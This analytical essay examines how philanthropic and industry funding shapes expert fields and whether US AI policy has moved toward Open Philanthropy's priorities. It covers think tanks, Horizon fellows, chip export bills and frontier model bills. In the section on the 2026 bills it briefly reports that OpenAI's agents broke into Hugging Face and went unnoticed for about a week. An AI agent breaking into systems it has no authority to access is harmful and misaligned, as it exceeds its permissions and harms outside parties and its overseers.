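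They started with the top 40 think tanks in each of two categories, foreign policy and defense, in the University of Pennsylvania's 2017 ranking. Many appeared in both, which left 53. They dropped seven with inadequate donor information and one that worked only on corruption and transparency, leaving 45. They then checked each one's published donors for companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

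They reported that all 45 think tanks had taken money from at least one such donor. By their figures, 58% had taken it from companies, 91% from governments and 56% from both. These percentages account for only 42 of the 45, though the gap barely affects the overall finding. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, ranked first for defense, listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million in funding from 11 such companies in fiscal year 2018.

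The result is less dramatic than it sounds because the definition is so broad. The 39 governments include every NATO member at the time, so a grant from Norway's foreign ministry for work on arms control counts the same as a check from Lockheed Martin. Probably few large think tanks avoided all of these donors.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. Asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers wouldn't like it, one replied "all the time." Direct censorship was less common, but one senior researcher had resigned after a director canceled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another said their former think tank had closed when a government that disliked its criticism of deterrence withdrew funding.

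The grant managers' accounts deserve particular weight because the managers had little reason to make their employers look bad. One manager at a weapons company hoped that recipients would hesitate to contradict the company's interests. A former manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future funding.

Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that both kinds of censorship mattered less than what they call perspective filtering. Donors fund the questions and institutions they like, and analysts with other views leave the field or aren't hired, so those who remain may believe everything they write. One analyst said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse."

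Thirteen interviews can establish that these things happen, but not how often. The researchers found some interviewees through recommendations from others, and they didn't intend the group to be representative. They also didn't compare the writing of think tanks that depend heavily on such donors with the writing of those that don't. That comparison is possible, since Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine critical of this funding, named the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists as groups that had taken no money from nuclear weapons producers in the previous year. But groups like these probably attract people who already favor arms control, so a difference in what they publish wouldn't be due only to money.

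James McGann compiled the ranking that Egeland and Pelopidas used. In an article carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, he called an earlier New York Times investigation of foreign donors to think tanks a "witch hunt" with "not a shred of evidence" that the money had compromised anyone. This is a fair objection to stories that only list donors, but it is weaker against testimony from the analysts themselves. McGann had written elsewhere that short-term, project-based funding was a challenge to think tanks' independence.

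Foundations that wanted to reduce nuclear risks saw far fewer results from their grants. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, notes that the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations concluded in the 1990s that grants had little chance of changing policy. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations have since also left the field. MacArthur was one of only two large foundations still in it, and Egeland and Pelopidas expected its departure to increase the relative influence of weapons companies and governments. A field with few donors can lose many of its independent experts if one foundation's board decides to stop funding it.

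### Building a field for certified wood

Foundations had a more visible success with forests. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, sets standards for logging and lets companies that meet them label their wood. The sociologist Tim Bartley studied its rise in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007).

In Bartley's account, a group of American foundations coordinated their grants to build a new field around forest certification, with bodies to write standards, inspectors to apply them, and buyers for the wood. This gave environmental groups reasons to join, including groups that preferred protest. Activists who threatened a retailer such as Home Depot with demonstrations could now ask it to sell certified wood, and their protests created demand for the label. Scholars had long argued about whether foundation money tames radical movements by rewarding their moderate members,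 but Bartley thought this question missed what had happened with forests.

The foundations funded one solution until it was ready to use, which made it more attractive than alternatives without comparable support, such as boycotts of tropical timber or stricter laws. They therefore didn't need to tell activists to stop protesting.

Some form of forest certification might have developed without the foundations, if more slowly. Governments had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and many environmentalists were already looking for alternatives to government action. The timber industry soon backed a competing label in the United States, which suggests that demand for a label didn't depend entirely on the foundations. But the foundations probably strongly influenced how quickly certification grew and who wrote the first standards.

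### Fisher and Bulmer on Rockefeller money

Scholars have long disputed whether funders create ideas or back people who already hold them. Between the world wars, Rockefeller charities paid for much of the growth of academic social science in the United States and Britain. In a 1983 article in *Sociology*, Donald Fisher argued that this money helped produce and reproduce hegemony. Hegemony is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for how a ruling class keeps power partly by making its view of the world seem like common sense. In Fisher's account, the charities favored social science that was useful for managing capitalist society, and scholars adapted to get the grants.

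Martin Bulmer replied in the same journal in 1984 that Fisher had attributed decisions to class interests when they had more ordinary explanations, and had given scholars too little credit for their own ideas. A good deal of historical evidence supports him. Beardsley Ruml, who directed the main Rockefeller fund for social science in the 1920s, was trained as a psychologist. Charles Merriam, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, was campaigning for more empirical research before the fund's money arrived.

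In the terms used for fellowships, Fisher described mainly a treatment effect and Bulmer a selection effect. To tell the two effects apart, a historian could compare what scholars published before and after their first grant, and read the proposals the foundations rejected. Bulmer's account fits better if grantees had been doing the same kind of work for years, and Fisher's fits better if they changed their methods shortly before applying.

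Even if Bulmer is right about every individual scholar, the foundations could still have changed the discipline. Suppose ten scholars want to run surveys and ten want to write about class conflict, and a foundation pays for assistants and students for the first ten only. After twenty years, most of the professors will have trained under survey researchers, even though the foundation never changed anyone's mind. Egeland and Pelopidas described the same filtering, which can happen without a conspiracy or dishonest scholars.

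The argument continues over newer cases. In *The Ford Foundation and the development of International Relations in China*, Parmar (2026) again uses the idea of hegemony, this time to explain how Ford helped establish the discipline in China.

### Who pays for AI safety

As in the Rockefeller case, the ideas behind AI safety came before most of the money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the risk of AI that humans can't control, dates from 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Open Philanthropy made its first grants on the subject in 2015. It didn't invent the concern, so it is more useful to ask how much its grants increased the field's size and influence.

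The amounts are large for a young field. Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, and its patrons' foundation have given about $150 million to four of the organizations in this dispute (CSET, RAND, the Tarbell Center and Horizon). Almost two-thirds of that went to CSET. The total excludes grants to university laboratories and technical research groups. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research in a single round of grants.

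Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each funder's share:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The index *H* is 1 if a single funder pays for everything. Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. Tarbell gets 89% of its money from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn, so *H* is about 0.80 and the equivalent number of funders is 1.25. CSET's figure would have been close to 1 in its early years. Horizon's can't be calculated because so much of its money passes through donor-advised funds.

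Organizations differ more in how much they depend on a funder than in the size of their grants. RAND received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018, so it did not need Open Philanthropy's $15 million to survive, though the money may have mattered a great deal to its AI researchers. The same sum would have been about half of what Horizon raised in three years.

These figures also describe individual organizations, while the 24% that Gates supplies is a share of a whole research field. A comparable figure for AI safety would depend on how the field is defined. Coefficient Giving would look dominant if the field included only nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk, but its share would be much smaller if the field also included government institutes, university research on reliable software and the safety teams inside AI companies.

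In 2025, Open Philanthropy set priorities by publishing a list of 21 research areas and inviting grant proposals in them. Scientists could propose any experiment within an area and report whatever they found. But a graduate student choosing a thesis topic that spring could see which subjects had funding.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined four parts of the AI safety field: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these sustain the field by supporting one another. Forums and career advisers bring in recruits, who produce research and forecasts that help persuade more people that the problem is urgent. As members move into companies, universities and policy organizations, they take the community's assumptions with them.

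The description is convincing, and it matches how several of the programs in this dispute recruit. But Ahmed and her co-authors chose settings inside the community, where members were likely to agree with one another. Most research fields have their own forums, prizes and career advice, so a comparison with another young field, such as research on algorithmic discrimination, would help show whether AI safety is unusually closed or just well funded. Their method also can't separate people the community persuaded from people who arrived already worried, or show what any of them would have studied without the grants.

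In Open Philanthropy's defense, its spokesperson told Politico that many of its AI grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. This is evidence against the idea that the grantmaker demands agreement. It would be stronger with dollar amounts, since a donor can give small grants to skeptics and large ones to allies. Egeland and Pelopidas mention donors who fund a few critics to avoid looking partisan.

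Even if half the money went to skeptics, it could still shape the field's agenda. A researcher who takes a grant to show that AI will not help terrorists make pathogens is still working on the funder's question. The findings may embarrass the funder, but the work adds to the number of people who can brief Congress about AI and pathogens. The HIV studies suggest that shares alone are not enough to conclude that other AI issues lost attention as a result.

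### What companies spend

Philanthropies spend a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

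Most of that money pays for products, so comparing it directly with grants for policy research would be misleading. But it also affects expertise. Many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and outside researchers often need the companies' permission or computing power to study those systems. Companies can therefore filter a good deal of research without funding any think tanks, by deciding which models outsiders may examine and which of their own employees' findings to publish.

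For policy work alone, the gap is narrower. Max Moran counts roughly three times as many lobbyists at six of the largest technology companies combined as Horizon has ever had fellows. Aides know to discount a lobbyist's advice because the lobbyist openly represents an employer. A fellow works inside the office as a member of the staff, and it is much less obvious how far aides should adjust for the topics the fellow's funder chose to support.

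Company money could still make philanthropic money more valuable. If the realistic alternative to a Coefficient Giving grant is a job at an AI company, the grant keeps available to government an expert who would otherwise work for a firm that government may want to regulate. If the alternative is a university post studying how AI affects welfare claimants, the grant moves an expert from one public problem to another. Researchers could find out which is more common by following people who narrowly missed out on AI safety grants, as Linos and colleagues did with fellowship finalists.

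## Whether AI policy moved toward the funders' priorities

When Politico investigated Horizon in 2023, critics warned that Open Philanthropy's network would distract Congress from the harms AI was already causing, lead to licensing of advanced AI and protect the leading companies. Congress has not enacted a licensing system since then, and there is little sign that lawmakers stopped working on present-day harms. In other areas, policy has moved toward what the funders wanted, or soon may. New limits on chip sales to China are close to passing, and lawmakers have proposed several bills on the most powerful models. But worry about China and a break-in by AI agents explain those developments at least as well as the fellowships do.

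### What critics feared and what Open Philanthropy wanted

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Critics often add lost jobs to these neglected harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would have only one chance to regulate AI before it lost interest.

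These fears were specific enough to be proven wrong, unlike most claims about influence. It's still a little unfair to score them as forecasts, because nobody attached a date or a probability to them.

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy and sat on Anthropic's board, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy. They included licenses for developing frontier models (the most capable ones), safety testing, incident reporting and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. We can compare later policy with this list to see whether it moved toward what the funder wanted, because the list predates nearly everything Congress has tried to do about frontier models.

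### Attention to present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of the crowding-out argument on the public. The three online experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

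The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller increase was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third study, all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

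One result does fit the critics' theory. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third study found an increase of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. The simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.16 points, which could be chance. So the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on the public, but they don't rule out a small one.

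The experiments are much weaker evidence about Congress. Survey respondents can worry about everything at once, but the critics were concerned about the limited time of committees and their staff. They also feared the influence of years of advice from people inside the office, whereas the experiments had participants read five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, similarly cautions that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

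A proper test would count hearings, bills and testimony by topic for several years before and after the fellows arrived. Nobody appears to have published such a count, but some partial counts exist.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. When the total is growing, as it was with aid for HIV, one topic can expand without shrinking the others. State legislators introduced another 191 bills in 2023 and enacted 14. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in law enforcement, six other states limited its use in profiling, and three restricted deepfakes in political advertising.

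State legislatures are a rough comparison group, because Horizon places its fellows in federal offices and think tanks. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks in state committee reports with those in research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, but the reports gave significantly less attention than the papers to severe, unlikely scenarios. If Congress talked about catastrophe much more than the states, the fellows would be one possible reason, and federal responsibility for national security would be another.

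*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, whose office had a Horizon fellow, chaired them. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so the hearings were not all about catastrophic risk. Leach argues that present harms were still overshadowed by the industry's promises of future benefits, its claims that AI is inevitable, and appeals to American values and competition with China. Ten witnesses came from industry. Leach gives the total number of witnesses as both 16 and 21, so the industry's share was either 63% or 48%.

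The largest count is in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often each of 684 federal laws, bills and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026 addressed 24 kinds of risk. Security, robustness and failures of governance came up more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. This seems to support the critics, at least on jobs, but the documents also rarely discussed dangerous interactions among AI agents, which many safety researchers worry about, and robustness problems can include ordinary failures such as a faulty benefits system.

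Hung and colleagues pooled six years of documents, so their totals can't show whether attention shifted after 2023. Their database came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, and they used Anthropic's Claude to classify the documents. Neither fact is a reason to think the counts are wrong, but a skeptic could easily recheck a sample by hand.

The Take It Down Act, one of the few AI measures Congress has enacted since 2023, deals with a present harm. The act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, but it had failed to do so for years before Horizon existed.

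Overall, the evidence is against the strong claim that catastrophic risk would displace everything else. It is still unknown whether Congress would have done more about bias or jobs without the network. Venkatasubramanian's worry about having only one chance now looks mistaken, since *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI three years later.

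### The failure of licensing

Licensing had serious support in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt it, and Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework that September. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended it to the House Science Committee.

By the spring of 2024, momentum for strict AI rules was gone. IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, which argued that such rules would let China take America's lead in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path." His co-chair, Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would address.

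President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was milder. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about their safety tests, but they didn't need permission to build the models. The order also had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy, which suggests that safety concerns didn't crowd out these other issues. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

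The funders' priorities fared better in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill in September 2024 but a year later signed a narrower one that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This law is probably the closest any state has come to Muehlhauser's list. The legislature had no Horizon fellows, so any influence the funders had there must have come through other channels, such as advocacy groups and researchers.

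### Chip exports

Policy on chip exports has changed direction several times, and people who wanted strict controls lost ground in 2025. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, tightened the limits a year later, and issued a rule in January 2025 extending controls to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the January rule in May 2025. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill.

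The funders' priorities have fared better this year. In July, Senator Jim Banks, whose office once hosted a Horizon fellow, got a tougher bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the next defense act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported a new Commerce Department rule in November and called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), Banks accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security.

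On December 3, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Banks's bill would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, though the government could still approve sales of the older H200 case by case. Congress had not passed the package as of early December.

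The fellowships existed throughout this period, so their presence can't explain why controls failed in December 2025 but came close to passing a year later. The scandal is a more likely explanation. The network may still have mattered, for example by helping offices prepare bills to use when the politics changed.

### The frontier model bills of 2026

Lawmakers in both parties have proposed rules for frontier models this year. The table takes its descriptions of these proposals from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). It also includes Representative Nathaniel Moran's earlier bill on incidents. The last column compares each proposal with Muehlhauser's 2023 list.

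| Sponsors | Main proposal | Similar idea on the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Moran (R) | Reporting of AI incidents | Yes |
| Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A "kill switch" for powerful models, and power for Homeland Security to order shutdowns | Yes, roughly |
| Kennedy (R) | A kill switch | Yes, roughly |
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | An Energy Department program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Yes |
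| Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Public safety frameworks from large developers, and a three-year block on state laws about AI development | No |
| Sanders (I) | A ban on superintelligence | No |

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax." *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The two senators had wanted licenses in 2023, so even the strongest advocates of licensing have proposed something milder.

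Four of the six proposals resemble an item on the 2023 list, but the overlap may not reflect the funders' influence, because the ideas are fairly obvious. Airlines have reported safety incidents for decades, and anyone worried about losing control of a machine is likely to think of an off switch.

Many lawmakers say that recent events persuaded them. In a September letter asking for quick action on AI bills, ten House members, three of them Republicans, cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, along with other incidents. They complained that OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Another safety bill is being written by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who investigated privately paid fellows in 2024. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel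 US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed sources who said the main motive for the bill was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the dangers of AI.

The dates suggest that these events explain the bills' urgency better than their content, and that much of the work on each bill was probably already done. Moran introduced the incident bill in June, before the break-in. Lieu introduced the shutdown bill two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed what had happened, which is very little time to write a bill from scratch. The Thune and Klobuchar bill builds on one that the two senators got through committee in the last Congress, their aides told Roll Call.

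A talent program could have influence here that would not appear in a list of causes. A fellow might spend a year on a draft that goes nowhere until an accident makes the office want it. Foundations prepared forest certification in much the same way, and it was ready when activists needed something to demand. But Moran, at least, took up AI with existing staff, and nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow wrote any of these bills.

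### Whether the leading companies gained

Raji expected licensing to benefit leading companies, while Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for frontier models would burden the biggest companies most. There is no federal law, so the benefit Raji expected has not occurred and neither prediction has been properly tested.

The Obernolte and Trahan bill gives each side something. Its duties fall on large developers, as the spokesperson predicted, but it would also block state laws, a provision technology companies have lobbied for. Some AI safety advocates oppose the bill because of that provision.

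The suspicion fits chip export controls better, although the critics Politico quoted in 2023 didn't mention them. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but they can help American AI developers by leaving them more chips and their Chinese rivals fewer. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested early, has urged the government to keep the controls. Many people who have never invested in an AI company also support them.

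### Lobbying, public opinion and China

Industry money is an obvious reason Congress has not regulated AI more strictly. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political network, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor lighter rules. But the industry isn't united, and Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Lobbying also doesn't always work. Companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision from a budget bill.

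Voters mostly want more regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. A member of Congress who reads such polls has a reason to propose a safety bill even if no fellow suggests one.

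Funders may also have influenced public opinion by paying for reporters and advocacy groups that warn about AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, at least for a few minutes. The real incidents of 2026 also contributed to the poll results, probably more than the funders did.

Concern about China may explain more of the policy shift than any other factor. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Democratic leaders and many Republicans share this concern. In September, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI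 export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Concern about competition with China also works against safety rules at home. Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China." A Congress that cared mainly about staying ahead would restrict chip exports but hesitate to restrict American developers, which is roughly what this Congress has done. If the safety network were the main influence, we would expect progress on both export controls and domestic safety rules. The network may still have played a smaller role, but national security explains the pattern better.

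### The campaign against effective altruism

The network's visibility has also made it a target for opponents. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous." *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws. The movement is easy to caricature because about 70% of its members lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated.

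Effective altruism is probably not why the administration opposes regulation. Trump had revoked Biden's order more than a year and a half earlier, and Forlini points to fears of losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. But the label may make a safety bill harder for Republicans to support. If so, the network's money and connections have had an effect its funders did not want, and a study limited to successes would miss it.

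It isn't clear that the attacks are working. The House letter, which three Republicans signed, came out two days after Trump's "hoax" post, and Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, rejected the word. Forlini also writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But a single poll can't show growth, and the break-in had already alarmed people.

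### Why wins and losses are poor evidence of influence

A law that matches a funder's aims may have passed for other reasons, and a funder can influence a bill that fails. For example, if grants raise a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 20%, they have doubled its chances, but it still has an 80% chance of failing, in which case people will say the money achieved nothing. If the bill passes, critics will credit the funder, although the chances are about even that it would have passed without the grants.

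Policy successes are hard to attribute when several groups want the same result. Many effective altruists, Anthropic, and senators who have distrusted China for years all support the chip bills, so if Congress passes them, that alone won't show who was responsible. A provision that only the funders' network wanted would be better evidence, especially if the sponsor had not considered it before a fellow arrived.

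The defeat of licensing shows why failed proposals are hard to interpret. It proves that the network couldn't get whatever it wanted, although some of the 2023 coverage implied that it could. But the early push for licenses may have helped the funders' cause by making Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program look moderate. It may also have hurt the cause by alarming IBM and Meta into organizing sooner. The votes in Congress can't show whether the push helped or hurt, because they would look the same either way.

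## Attributing a policy to a program

Outcomes alone are poor evidence of influence, so attributing a policy to a program takes evidence about what happened between the grant and the vote. Political scientists who study lobbying have the same problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) sorts their methods into three types: comparing policies with what an interest group wanted, asking people who they think was influential, and reconstructing a decision step by step.

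### Preferences and reputations

Preference attainment measures how close a decision came to what a group wanted. Checking this year's AI bills against Luke Muehlhauser's 2023 list is a crude version. The method can pick up influence that left no trace, such as a private phone call, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once. But how close a decision came to a group's goal doesn't measure how far the group moved policy.

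Suppose a funder wants a complete ban on chip exports, which is 10 on a scale where 0 means no limits. If Congress chooses 4 and would have chosen 2 without the funder, the funder misses its goal by 6 points but has moved policy by 2. If Congress chooses 8 and would have done so anyway, the funder misses by only 2 points but has not changed policy. Dür describes a study of the 1992 climate convention that gave the United States less influence than the European Union or Japan. The method gave higher scores to positions closer to the final text, so the United States may have scored lower because its position was extreme.

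*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, by Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, uses simulations and European data to show that findings about lobbying success depend on which measure researchers choose. Dür cites an American project that followed 98 issues and found that a group's financial resources predicted success only weakly, which is a reason not to infer influence from the size of a grant.

Reputational surveys take less work. Researchers ask groups how influential they and their rivals are, or they ask outside experts. Respondents can consider every channel of influence, but their answers measure reputation rather than actual influence. In European trade policy, nonprofits complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the nonprofits. Experts may also repeat what they have read. If congressional staff were surveyed about Horizon today, their answers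 would partly reflect whether they had seen Politico's coverage.

### Process tracing and contribution analysis

Researchers who use process tracing often sort evidence by how much it can prove. In a hoop test, they look for something that should be there if a claim is true. For example, if a fellow wrote part of a bill, the fellow should have been in the office while colleagues were drafting it. Failing the test nearly rules out the claim, but passing it proves little, because many other people were in the office too.

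In a smoking-gun test, evaluators look for evidence that would be hard to explain unless the claim were true, such as an early draft of a bill in the fellow's handwriting. Most people who influence a bill don't leave such a draft. According to BetterEvaluation, a resource site for evaluators, failing this test weakens a claim without eliminating it. MandE News' *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* adds that uncommon evidence of this kind is more persuasive than common evidence.

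Dür warns that researchers who trace a process strictly tend to miss influence, because they treat a gap in the records as evidence that nothing happened. They also rely on interviews with people who may exaggerate, conceal or misremember. And they usually pick controversial decisions, so even many such studies may not be representative. Since preference attainment tends to overstate influence, Dür recommends combining the two methods. Their errors won't necessarily cancel out, but if they give different results for a bill, researchers can look at it more closely.

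John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for cases where nobody can run an experiment. The evaluator writes down how the program is supposed to produce its result, gathers evidence for each link and considers other explanations, then looks for more evidence where the account is weakest and revises the account. For Horizon, the links would run from recruitment to placement, from placement to the fellow's work, and from that work to something the office did. The public record covers placement well, but it contains little about the work and almost nothing about what the office did because of it.

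Mayne's method is useful for deciding what to investigate next, but it doesn't estimate how much a program contributed to a bill. Concluding that a program contributed is very easy, because nearly anyone who worked on a bill contributed to it.

Comparing texts can supply some of the missing evidence. A researcher compares a fellow's memo with the office's successive drafts and the final law, looking for passages that appear in the memo first. Computerized text analysis, which Klüver (2009) brought to the study of lobbying in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, makes it practical to compare many documents.

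But two texts can share wording because both drew on the same source. The GAIN AI Act would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so any two drafts of it would share much of that law's vocabulary. An unusual phrase or a shared mistake would be better evidence that one text drew on the other. Text comparison also misses advice that kept something out of a bill, unless the earlier drafts survive.

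### A fellow and the GAIN AI Act

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its simplest form:

*odds after* = *odds before* × (*chance of the evidence if the claim is true* / *chance if it is false*)

The claim is that Horizon's fellow in Senator Jim Banks's office materially shaped the GAIN AI Act, meaning that without the fellow the bill would have had different provisions or come much later. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Each row of the table starts again from 20%.

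| Finding | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office is on a list of Horizon's hosts | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The fellow was there during the drafting | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| The fellow left before the drafting began | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| A search finds a draft in the fellow's hand | 30% | 2% | 79% |
| A search finds no such draft | 70% | 98% | 15% |

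The first finding, that the office had a fellow, doesn't change the researcher's 20% estimate because the researcher found the office on a list of hosts. Every office on that list has had a fellow, whether or not the fellow did anything there, so the estimate already took this into account. The presence of fellows could be evidence in a study that began with all the offices that wrote chip bills and found more fellows there than in similar offices that didn't.

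The draft is 15 times more likely if the claim is true (30%) than if it is false (2%). It raises the odds that the claim is true from 0.25 to 3.75, which is a probability of 79% (3.75/4.75). The ratio isn't higher because junior staff sometimes write down what their bosses have already decided.

A critic who gave the claim a 50% chance before seeing the draft would give it 94% afterwards, and a defender who started at 5% would end at 44%. They would still disagree, but the defender could no longer dismiss the claim. Further evidence counts in full only if it is independent. A colleague's memory of the fellow's role adds very little if it comes only from seeing the same draft.

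The Washington Examiner's evidence was much weaker than a draft would be. Banks's office did not answer its questions about the fellow, but congressional offices ignore many questions from reporters, so that silence is about as likely whether or not the fellow influenced the policy.

Even a draft would not show what would have happened without the fellowship. If there were an even chance that another staffer would have written much the same bill, the probability that the fellowship made the difference would be about 40%, half of 79%. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, so the fellowship would have influenced a proposal rather than a law.

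### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Investigators have more direct evidence about RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND is a research organization, not a fellowship, but it has hosted Horizon fellows, and a later Open Philanthropy grant helped pay for a technology policy training program there.

In October 2023, days before Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. Politico reported the recorded remarks that December.

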